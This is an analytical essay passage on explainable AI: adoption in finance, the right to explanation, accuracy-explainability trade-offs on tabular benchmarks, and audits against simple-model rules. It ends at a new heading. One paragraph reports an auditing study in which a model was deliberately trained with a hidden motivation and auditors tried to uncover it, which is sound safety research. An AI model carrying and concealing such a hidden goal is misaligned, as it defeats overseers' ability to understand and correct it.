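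Meanwhile, Anthropic was selling AI to financial firms. Its *Building AI agents for financial services* (2025) said that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, were moving beyond pilot programmes. In May 2026, The Next Web reported that the company had released about ten ready-made agents for financial work, including credit memos and underwriting. On Anthropic's page *Transform financial services with Claude*, the chief executive of the insurer AIG praises Claude's speed and accuracy rather than its explanations, saying that early use made underwriting reviews more than five times faster and raised data accuracy from 75% to over 90%.

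Interpretability was still unreliable in the month of the finance release, when Anthropic warned that explanations from its newest method could be wrong. Some high-stakes financial work therefore seems to have opened to opaque models before the advance Amodei hoped for. Final decisions may be different. A banker can check a credit memo against the borrower's accounts before the bank lends, but if a model refuses a mortgage by itself, the bank has to find the reasons.

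### Five routes from explanation to adoption

**Users trust the output.** According to McKinsey's *Building AI trust*, understanding a system's outputs leads people to trust it, and trust leads them to use it. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and gives no reasons, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. Hinton used a very similar choice between surgeons to suggest the opposite, but both examples are hypothetical. Better evidence would come from giving explanations to a random half of a system's users and following both halves for some months. If the users with explanations kept using the system more, that would confirm this route to adoption. The extra use would be good news if it came mostly when the system's advice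 was right.

**Engineers find faults sooner.** Explanations can help in this way even if no user sees them. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The company's natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into text, helped researchers find the training data that had caused this. Anthropic also tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the method identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for an auditor using other interpretability tools.

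To connect such results with adoption, a company would have to compare how long similar faults take to fix with and without the tools, and then check whether its products reach customers earlier. They might not, because engineers who find more faults may postpone a release.

**Risk officers and auditors can sign off.** The consultancy Deloitte expects interpretability to be a practical necessity in regulated industries, partly because regulators have long required financial institutions to manage the risks of their models. Suppose the lender's risk officer blocks the neural network because she cannot tell how it would treat applicants in a recession. A faithful account of how the network uses income might satisfy her, but so might a test on data from the last recession. The best evidence that explanations speed up approval would be records of a committee rejecting a model because it lacked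 an explanation, then accepting the same model after someone explained it.

Approval can also depend on other kinds of openness. EMARKETER's *Anthropic makes several plays to win over Wall Street* describes an agent for investigating money laundering. Its makers say it will improve auditability as well as speed, and its early adopters include BMO and Amalgamated Bank. A record of which transactions the agent examined could satisfy an auditor without showing how the model judged them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and cites bank supervisors as a precedent. The evaluators would check the training process and the company's safety practices as well as the finished model, so their approval might depend little on explanations.

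**Explanations can help lawyers and insurers assign liability.** An explanation may show who was to blame for a wrongful loan refusal. A lender that knows which losses it would have to bear may be more willing to launch an AI system, and an insurer may charge it less. But an explanation can also expose the lender to claims that could not otherwise be proved, and a contract can assign liability without one. FIS, a bank software supplier, is building the anti-money-laundering agent with Anthropic. Its chief executive, quoted in National Mortgage News' *Anthropic launches bank-friendly AI agents, vendor alliances*, promises a trusted provider that governs the agents and stands between a bank's customers and the AI. Some banks may care more about having a supplier to hold responsible than about having an explanation. The liability argument would be stronger if insurers charged less to cover explainable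 systems than opaque ones with the same error rates, particularly if more firms then bought the explainable systems.

**Buyers can compare products.** Two models with the same accuracy on past loans may behave differently on new ones, and a lender that can see what each model relies on may choose better, or buy when it would otherwise have waited. But a buyer can rarely tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research by Han and others in which laypeople based their trust on how faithful an explanation was to the model, while domain experts based theirs on how well it matched what they already believed. An expert buyer might choose the product whose explanations match her own views. Researchers could test whether explanations help by asking buyers to choose between products whose later performance the researchers already know. If explanations help,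 buyers who see them should choose the better product more often and put off fewer purchases.

### Where the chain can break

The most discussed way that explanations could speed adoption is by increasing users' trust, which depends on several steps. Suppose 100 of the lender's officers ignore its model, and the lender adds explanations. Perhaps 70 officers understand them. Of these, 35 trust the model more as a result, while others see that it gives weight to something they consider irrelevant and trust it less. Of the 35, perhaps 20 have the time and their manager's permission to use it. The lender has gained 20 users, or fewer if some officers who already used the model see something they dislike and stop.

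The psychologists in DARPA's programme allowed for the possibility, in their model of the process, that explanations would make users perform worse or trust a system inappropriately. The evaluation therefore measured satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust separately.

People may also distrust AI for reasons that have little to do with whether they understand its outputs. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports Amodei's view that people worry that companies or governments are looking for new ways to take advantage of them. A refused applicant who suspects this of the lender will probably not change her mind because a chart shows that missed payments lowered her score by 95 points. She might reasonably question whether the lender chose the chart to serve its own interests.

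People can also adopt AI without an explanation of how it works. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* reports an objection to Amodei's case from the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor, who considers interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient". It does look unnecessary for adoption, since many firms use language models that nobody can fully explain. They may be satisfied with good results, or with having a person check the work.

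People's statements about explanations are a weak guide to their actions. In McKinsey's 2024 survey, 40% of respondents called explainability a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% were working to reduce it. McKinsey also reports that the number of companies adopting AI surged that year. Managers may sincerely want explanations and still buy systems without them. To show that explanations cause adoption, researchers would need cases where a firm changed its decision because an explanation became available.

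Many who make this claim sell AI products or advice. McKinsey and Deloitte advise companies on AI. McKinsey lists five areas in which explainability can pay for itself, including user adoption, but gives no measured return for any of them. In a sales guide, Anthropic (2025) and Amazon's cloud business tell financial firms that their agents must "explain every decision they make", and then recommend Claude. Multimodal's *What Claude Got Right About AI* (2026) argues that language models like Claude cannot meet the legal requirements for explaining credit decisions, and recommends purpose-built agents instead. These sellers may be right, and they know their customers well, but they have little reason to publicise customers who bought explanations and left the system unused.

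### How both views can be true

Explanations can speed up a system's development even when a legal duty to explain its decisions delays its launch. Suppose an attribution chart helps the lender's engineers find a fault in two weeks instead of two months, but the lender's lawyers then spend six months deciding whether the reasons given for the network's decisions satisfy the law. Interviewing only the engineers would give a very different impression from interviewing only the lawyers.

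The balance also varies between systems. Ramachandram and colleagues describe radiologists who read scans of stroke patients, where a detailed explanation of each image could delay urgent treatment. Requiring full explanations there would make the system less useful, but a short note on which part of the scan looked abnormal might persuade a doctor to act on the result. Detailed explanations could still help the hospital decide whether to buy the system.

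Amodei's 2025 essay combines the two views. He wanted far more work on interpretability, partly to open up new uses, but he opposed requiring companies to examine their models this way, because the methods were so immature that it was unclear what a law should specify. He favoured, however, making companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also did not want every system in use as soon as possible, because he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how the most powerful future systems work. He hoped that the United States and its allies could use part of any lead in AI to give interpretability time to catch up.

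## The view that some decisions should wait until they can be explained

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers' performance, and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh uses the case to argue for a right to explanation. Someone who agrees with Bax can accept that demands for explanation slow adoption and still defend them, because the city arguably should have waited until it could explain the scores.

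### Knowing the rules

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and sets three conditions it must meet. It must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

This view rests on an interest that Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know an institution's rules to have a say in them, plan around them and challenge mistakes. The interest matters a great deal when people cannot realistically avoid an institution that has power over them, such as a court or a welfare office. The argument also covers private firms that control something people need, such as lenders.

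For Vredenburgh, the right requires a high-level description of the rules, the reasons for them, and general facts about what causes the outcomes they reward, but not an account of the model's calculations. The lender would say that it considers income, missed payments and debt, and explain why these matter and what tends to help borrowers repay. People should also have free access to experts. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, some people received denials that gave only "failure to cooperate" as the reason, and they no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

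A general description of how an algorithm works can be enough for people to correct its mistakes. The Australian government used an algorithm that estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. It wrongly sent debt notices to people with seasonal work, who had earned little or nothing in some fortnights. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own case.

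But that method was one simple calculation with an obvious flaw. If a neural network made the decision, the applicant whose record includes two of another person's missed payments might still benefit from a statement of policy and a copy of her file. She could learn from the policy that missed payments count, and see that her file lists three when she missed only one. These documents would help her less if her file were correct and the network had weighed the facts badly. Buijsman (2026) points out that a person can accept every fact and still dispute the reasoning, and that information about a system's goals, error rates and biases does not show what the reasoning was.

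The most doubtful part of Vredenburgh's case is the claim that explanations of algorithms are cheap. Vredenburgh makes this claim partly because computer scientists can build a simpler model that imitates a complicated one. Rudin replies that an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the applicant cannot tell whether her explanation is one of the wrong ones. A counterfactual is easier to check, because the lender can run the model again. But Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that counterfactuals depend on subjective choices. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant either that she needed fewer missed payments or that she needed an income of 77,500, and the lender decides which she hears.

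Vredenburgh agrees that a false explanation is useless or harmful, and accepts that some systems may allow only vague and somewhat inaccurate explanations. If such a system makes high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute things people are entitled to, and gives them no chance to learn how to comply, the right to explanation requires waiting to use it until it can be explained adequately.

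Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation. They argue that in some decisions nobody can state the criteria in advance, and that requiring true and checkable explanations would make those decisions worse. Hiring for a new kind of job might be an example. They think legality, fairness and trust can still justify a duty to explain in particular cases. Their objection seems weaker for loans, since a lender knows it wants people who will repay.

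### Appealing a decision

According to the due-process argument, an institution that can punish people or withhold benefits must let them challenge its mistakes. To challenge a decision, a person has to identify a wrong fact or a bad reason. If nobody can say what the reasons were, she has nothing to dispute and the appeal body has nothing to review. The institution should therefore not make such decisions until somebody can give the reasons for them. The argument is strongest for criminal defendants who receive long sentences based on opaque algorithms, whom *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI* (Deeks, 2019) lists among the people affected.

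A right to appeal may not by itself help someone who doesn't know she has grounds to use it. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal regulator. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants with the same evidence would not have known it was worth a complaint.

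The due-process argument is weakest in claiming that a reviewer needs the original reasons, because a reviewer can also decide the case afresh. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI system pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without AI assistance. Everyone whose claim is refused therefore gets a decision from a person who can explain it, even if the system is opaque. A lender whose system refuses 10,000 applications a year could do the same. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time employees. The lender would lose some accuracy if its officers judged these cases worse than the system does, but it would not have to wait for anyone to explain the system.

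### Whether the rules are justified

An institution's published rules can be unacceptable even if everyone understands them. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) object that explanations designed to help people get a better result next time take the rules for granted and shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people the system judges. They want someone to ask "Why are these the rules?"

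They separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot make sense of them. Explanation methods address only inscrutability. Once people can see the rules, they usually judge them by intuition, which worked for the pneumonia model because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. It would have worked less well if the model had relied on skin cancer, which has no obvious connection with pneumonia.

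People can also intuitively come up with a convincing story for almost any pattern. Selbst and Barocas cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which seems natural because people associate wolves with snow. While writing, the two remembered differently which animal had been photographed in snow. They took this as a sign that the story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

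Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document what they were trying to achieve, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how staff would use the results. Developers could publish this as an impact statement, or keep it private until a court or regulator asked for it. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data that predict default for no apparent reason. The model refuses Black applicants more often, and some of them sue. If the law required an intuitive link between the data and repayment, the lender would lose. But its records might show that the team had tested the model with and without the data, and that using the data had narrowed the racial gap. In that case, banning the data would harm the Black applicants the lawsuit was meant to protect.

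With a documentation requirement, an institution would have to wait for good records rather than a full explanation of its model. A lender could simplify its model and still be unable to defend the rules, or it could justify using a network that nobody can fully explain. Keeping good records should also take much less time than working out how a large network operates. But a refused applicant would learn little about her own case from these records, and their accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that writes them. Selbst and Barocas concede that some models would remain hard to judge even with full documentation.

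### Rudin's rule

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule is narrower than the full title of Rudin's paper, which calls for using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Rudin believes that equally accurate interpretable models are usually available. If that is right, the stricter version would rule out many black boxes.

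Rudin objects on moral grounds that the companies selling these models lose nothing when a model makes an individual mistake. A typing error, for example, may lead to an excessive prison sentence. COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Judges must also consider facts that the score leaves out. According to Rudin, these include the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that it is left out.

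Complying with the rule might not take long. Rudin thinks that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the obstacle is commercial. She suggests, among other remedies, paying developers a lump sum for models that anyone could then use. The rule also permits a black box that outperforms every interpretable model, so it would allow Hinton's AI surgeon if no interpretable system could match it. Babic and Cohen accept that an interpretable model may sometimes be less accurate, but they would rather face that loss openly than rely on post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". Rudin warns that applying even the narrower rule too broadly could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning would help.

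### Whether an audit would do

Some critics would drop the right to explanation and check results instead. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that a satisfactory explanation must identify what made a difference to a decision, in a way that helps people judge the decision's fairness or protect their autonomy. Opaque systems may not be able to provide such explanations, so Taylor recommends judging them by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that the most popular versions of the right are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of achieving the same goals. They accept that people can catch some unjustified decisions only with an explanation, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

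Audits are good at finding patterns across groups. Under US hiring guidance, selecting a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group is evidence of discrimination. If the lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 75%, so an auditor using the same threshold would ask the lender to justify its model. Vredenburgh approves of requiring an explanation when there is evidence of unfairness.

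An audit would probably miss the applicant whose record wrongly includes another person's missed payments, because one wrong refusal barely changes the approval rates. Even if only 1% of the lender's 10,000 yearly refusals rested on mistaken records, 100 people a year would have good grounds for an appeal. Whether or not they have a right to an explanation, they need some way to discover the mistake.

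### What waiting costs a borrower and a patient

Rejecting an accurate system also harms people. Suppose again that the lender's network misjudges 150 of every 1,000 applicants, including 80 good borrowers it wrongly refuses, while its scorecard misjudges 180, including 100 good borrowers it wrongly refuses. Keeping the scorecard would then deny loans to 20 more good borrowers. They have a complaint that Vredenburgh cannot ignore, since the burdens a right imposes must be justifiable to each person.

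The scorecard's reasons would help some of the 100 get their refusals reversed. If more than 20 succeeded, the scorecard would leave fewer good borrowers without a loan than a network whose refusals nobody could contest. But one in five is a high success rate, and the lender could instead use the network and offer each refused applicant a checked counterfactual and a fresh review. Waiting is easiest to defend if the lender would offer neither.

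Suppose an opaque system detects 90 of every 100 cancers and doctors detect 80. While the hospital waits for an explanation, doctors miss 10 more cancers in every 100 than the system would, and those patients cannot recover the lost time by appealing. Self-advocacy also matters less in diagnosis, because a patient cannot qualify for a healthy scan by learning the rules, and doctors can check a suspected tumour with a biopsy. She needs reasons more when she has to choose a treatment. Buijsman cites Chan's argument that doctors must be able to explain their diagnoses and recommendations to respect patients' dignity and autonomy.

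Hospitals can often meet the need for explanation without waiting for explainable AI. In a Swedish breast-screening study that Buijsman describes, one radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, in place of the usual two radiologists, and either could refer a woman for further tests. Screening became more sensitive and took less work, and doctors could explain the final diagnosis from the follow-up tests. Another system suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. A patient denied the last intensive-care bed because of an opaque score, however, would have no later test to rely on and might have grounds to object.

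### Which decisions should wait

The arguments for waiting are strongest when an institution punishes people or denies them something they are entitled to, those people cannot go elsewhere, and nobody decides their case afresh. Sentencing and welfare decisions can meet all three conditions. Vredenburgh also counts credit as an entitlement, but thinks detailed explanations matter less where lenders use different scoring models, since someone rejected under one may be accepted under another.

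Job applications are a middle case. Vredenburgh considers one employer's rejection less serious than a refusal of credit, and would require an explanation mainly when there is evidence of discrimination. A rejection matters more if many employers use the same test, as Behm's experience suggests. The arguments give little reason to delay film recommendations, or a system that only approves insurance claims, because nobody needs to appeal an approval.

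Karlan and Kugelberg object that supporters of a right to explanation demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. Vredenburgh's version of the right covers decisions made by people as well as by machines, so a welfare office that stops someone's payments owes that person an explanation even if a clerk made the decision. But Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, and perhaps stricter.

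## Whether explainable models predict less well

The downside of requiring an explainable model depends on how much accuracy is lost. The invented lender's scorecard made 30 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than its neural network, but real gaps may be larger, smaller or absent. Researchers use the term "accuracy–explainability trade-off" for the idea that understandable models generally predict less well. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes such a trade-off as common in machine learning, particularly with neural networks. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and explainability must conflict. She complains that a chart DARPA used to illustrate the trade-off had no data behind it and no units on its axes.

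### Tables of records

Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with a row for each borrower and columns for income and missed payments. On well-prepared data of this kind, she says, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models. (Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it.) She draws on her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by studying the results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models had few features. Rudin also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does.

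Rudin advocates interpretable models, but broader comparisons also suggest that simpler or more explainable models often lose little or no accuracy. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand had found more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study of nearly 100 datasets in which a more explainable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of them but was less accurate on the rest.

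In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained three opaque models and four interpretable ones on each of two public policy problems. One was to find Portuguese pupils at risk of failing, when a school could tutor at most 25% of its pupils. The other was to find homes in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, when tax assessors could inspect at most 25% of homes. In both cases, the best opaque model was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best interpretable one.

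For the assessors, the two kinds of model differed more on the top-ranked homes than in overall accuracy. The best opaque model was correct for about 85% of the homes it ranked in its top 25%, and the best interpretable model for about 78%. An office that inspected 250 of 1,000 homes would therefore find about 212 valuable ones with the opaque model and 195 with the interpretable one. For the pupils, both kinds of model reached 77% on this measure.

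Bell and colleagues also asked 168 people working in education and 168 working in property to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. Participants did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. The researchers suspect that extra information, such as a diagram of a decision tree, overloaded them. A lender that gives up accuracy for an interpretable model may therefore not get the understanding it hoped for. But participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and an expert who studies a model for weeks may notice things they could not, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma.

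### Pretrained models for tables

Since then, developers have produced a new kind of opaque model for tables. A pretrained tabular model usually learns how columns tend to be related from large numbers of artificial tables. Given records of a lender's past borrowers and whether they repaid, it then predicts whether new applicants will repay, without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents one with 220 million internal numbers. The company says that such models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks.

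The scores below are from TabArena, a public leaderboard covering 51 datasets and 99 methods, as Cheng, Gao and colleagues reproduced it in *TabAbax* (2026). The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an interpretable model like the one Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia data. The scores for LightGBM, CatBoost, the EBM and the linear model are the best each achieved, after tuning and averaging several versions.

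| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average shortfall from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo ratings depend on which method beats which. Under the usual formula, LightGBM's 156-point lead over the EBM means it should predict better on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%. The ratings don't show the size of each win, so the last column matters more to a lender. It shows how far the best method's error is below the error of the method in that row, as an average percentage across datasets. With these average shortfalls, if the best method had an error of 10, the EBM would have an error of 12.6,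 LightGBM 12.1 and Kumo-Tabular 10.5.

Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees, the main rivals when she made it, but less well against the newest models. LightGBM's lead over the EBM also depends on the task. It is 114 points on the 38 datasets that involve sorting cases into classes, such as repaid or defaulted, and 365 points on the 13 that involve predicting a quantity.

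The gap is known to come from combinations of features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) places scoring systems at the simple end of a family called generalized additive models, which add up the effects of the features and let each effect follow a curve of any shape. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that these models predict less well when the outcome depends mostly on complicated combinations. An EBM can score pairs of features, so it could learn the lender's joint penalty for missed payments and debt. If the risk rose only when a borrower had missed payments, debt and a new job together, the EBM would capture at most part of the pattern, while boosted trees could learn all of it.

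Some researchers are trying to make the new models easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last stage of a pretrained model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. The modified model performed about as well as other pretrained models on 55 datasets. A lender could see, for example, that a predicted default risk of 70% came from two past borrowers who defaulted, weighted 50% and 20%, and one who repaid, weighted 30%. But the earlier stages determine which borrowers count as similar, and these stages remain opaque.

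### How comparisons mislead

With default settings, LightGBM has a rating of 1,184 on TabArena and the EBM 1,191, so comparing the two without tuning would suggest that interpretability does not reduce performance. Tuning only LightGBM would put the gap at 219 points instead of 156. Averaging several EBMs makes the combined model harder to interpret, and without this step the EBM's rating is 1,220. Ratings from different dates are not comparable. LightGBM had 1,532 when *TabArena* (2025) introduced the leaderboard, and its rating has probably fallen more because of new competitors than because of LightGBM itself.

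The measured gap in accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is tested. Rudin objects to comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes. A lender that tried only one interpretable method could easily overestimate how much accuracy it would lose with an interpretable model. Trying several takes time, and Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

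**Choice of benchmark.** Researchers often publish comparisons to introduce a new model, and Billa and colleagues warn that this can bias the results in the model's favour. The results of even a careful benchmark depend on which datasets and models it includes. *Beyond IID* (2026) examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. Most of the others were duplicates, did not represent a real application or had not come from a prediction task. It compared 11 models, and only the linear one was interpretable, so the results reveal little about how much predictive performance a lender would lose by choosing an EBM.

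Most benchmarks hold back random rows of a table for testing. *Beyond IID* explains that this can be a mistake, depending on how the model will be used. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can test a model on a random sample of them. A bank that wants to stop new fraud should train the model on older transactions and test it on later ones, because a random sample lets the model benefit from patterns that won't be available when it is in use. Similarly, a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere needs to know how it performs in hospitals that were not in the training data.

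The pretrained models in *Beyond IID* did best on small tables and random samples, but did worse than boosted trees and conventional neural networks on very large tables and on groups absent from training. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps, though tuned neural networks still do better on large tables, new groups and later periods. A lender could therefore choose an opaque model for an advantage that disappears in the next recession. An interpretable model can also fail in a recession, but the lender's staff may more easily see which assumption no longer holds.

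### Images, speech and language

For images, no model that a person can follow directly predicts nearly as well as the best neural networks. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and none of them means much alone. A dark pixel may belong to a tumour, a rib or the background, depending on the pixels around it, and a tumour can appear almost anywhere. A scorecard that gave each pixel its own points would therefore be useless. Speech has the same problem, since one number in a recording does not identify a word. A scorecard for text could give points to words, but it would struggle to tell "she repaid the loan, not the overdraft" from "she repaid the overdraft, not the loan".

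Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but says researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into these models without losing accuracy. A network might, for instance, compare parts of a new image with parts of stored examples and show the matches. A doctor could then judge whether the matches look sensible, but could not follow how the network measured their similarity. INSEAD Knowledge, which generally recommends trying simple models first, says an opaque model may be the only feasible option for some image tasks and for generative AI.

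Requiring an interpretable model for these tasks would amount to the kind of ban New and Castro warned about. But a regulator could demand tests on patients from other hospitals, or a record of what the system gets wrong and for whom. It could also require an organisation to keep the opaque part of a decision small. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and lists any missed rent payments with their dates, and the scorecard then uses the number of missed payments. Nobody can follow how the model read the statements, but the applicant can check the list against her records, and the lender can explain every later step.

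Tables can also contain text and images, such as the notes a loan officer adds to a file. In one of Prior Labs' tests, separate neural networks turned text and images into lists of numbers, which the standard version of TabPFN-3.5 then used. If an interpretable model took such numbers as inputs, only the final step would be easy to follow.

### What a small gap is worth

Suppose a large lender approves 80,000 loans a year and 3.0% of them default. If an opaque model cut the default rate to 2.8%, there would be 2,240 defaults instead of 2,400. If each default costs £5,000, the 160 fewer defaults would save the lender £800,000 a year.

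The lender has to subtract the extra costs of using the opaque model from the £800,000 it saves on defaults. Validation, meaning independent testing before launch and regular checks afterwards, might cost £300,000 a year more than it would for a scorecard. Applicants who don't understand their refusals might make 1,500 more complaints, which at £200 each would add another £300,000. The lender would still be £200,000 better off. With the same gap in accuracy, a lender a tenth of the size would save £80,000 on defaults and spend £30,000 on extra complaints, but the extra validation might still cost £300,000, leaving it £250,000 worse off.

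The smaller lender would also struggle to tell whether the gap was real. If it tested each model on a separate group of 10,000 loans, chance alone would typically shift the difference in default rates by about 0.24 percentage points, more than the 0.2 points it was trying to measure.

These sums leave out what wrong refusals cost applicants, and in medicine a small gap in accuracy can cost lives.

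### Simple models or audits

A regulator worried about opaque models could restrict lenders to simple ones, or let them use complex models and audit the results. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares the two policies mathematically. In their model, the lender wants scores that predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator also has another goal, such as a smaller gap between racial groups, but can understand only a weighted sum of a few inputs.

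If the regulator allows only simple formulas, it can get exactly the formula it wants by setting the weights, but that formula may predict badly. Under an audit, the lender can use any formula, and the regulator sees a simple summary of it, the weighted sum of a few inputs that best matches the formula's scores. The regulator sets the weights in this summary, and the lender chooses the rest of the formula.

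Let L be the score an applicant would get from the lender's preferred formula, and R the score from the regulator's. When the two want different scores for the same applicants, the audit is better for the regulator if

smallest average of (L − R − a)² < smallest average of (R − b)²,

where a can be any weighted sum of the inputs in the audit, and b any weighted sum of the inputs allowed in a simple model. The left side measures how much of the disagreement the audit misses. The right side measures how far the best simple model falls short of what the regulator wants. Restricting lenders to simple models is therefore the better policy only if the disagreement is harder to capture in a few inputs than the regulator's ideal score is.

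Sometimes the lender and regulator agree on each applicant's risk but care about different groups of applicants. They have no conflict over a complex model trained on enough data, because it can make the best available prediction for everyone. A simple model has to trade accuracy for some groups against accuracy for others, so the lender and regulator may disagree about which groups to favor.

The audit also has to cover the right inputs. Suppose having a credit line secured on a home is a good sign for repayment in normal times but a bad one in a recession. A lender that cares about average results might count it in an applicant's favour, while a regulator worried about a recession would count it against her. An audit that covered only past defaults, because they best predict repayment, would miss this disagreement. Blattner and colleagues show that the audit should instead cover the inputs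 that best predict where the lender and regulator disagree.

The test used about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each person. The complex models were boosted trees, and the simple ones were linear regressions on five variables. The approval gap is how much more often a model approved non-minority applicants than minority applicants, in percentage points. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default).

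| Policy | Approval gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no audit | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, audit of five variables that predict repayment | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, audit of five variables that predict minority status | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five-variable model preferred by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable model preferred by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

Both audits produced a smaller approval gap and more accurate predictions than either simple model. A second imagined regulator, who worried about losses in a recession, also did better with an audit. The ordering stayed the same when Blattner and colleagues used ten or twenty variables instead of five.

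This is good evidence against a rule that limits lenders to a handful of variables, but weaker evidence against interpretable models in general. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, so discarding variables caused about 85% of the lender's simple model's loss in accuracy. A commercial credit score, used as the only input, had an error of 0.1031, which beat both five-variable models and matched the second audit. An EBM might have done better still, but Blattner and colleagues did not test one. A person could not work through a 518-term formula in reasonable time, but a lender could still say how many points each term added or subtracted.

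The trick that fooled LIME and SHAP should not work on such an audit, because the summary uses real applicants' scores. But like an audit of approval rates, this audit would not help a refused applicant find a mistake in her own file.

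## Whether explanations make people more willing to use AI

A lender might choose a less accurate model that its loan officers can understand, hoping they will use it more. Researchers have tested this idea in shops, hospitals, job centres and laboratories, but they have measured different things. Some ask people whether they trust a system or feel sure of a decision. Others count how often people accept its advice. Some also check whether the decisions were right, because people can accept more advice without making better decisions.

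### In shops, hospitals and job centres

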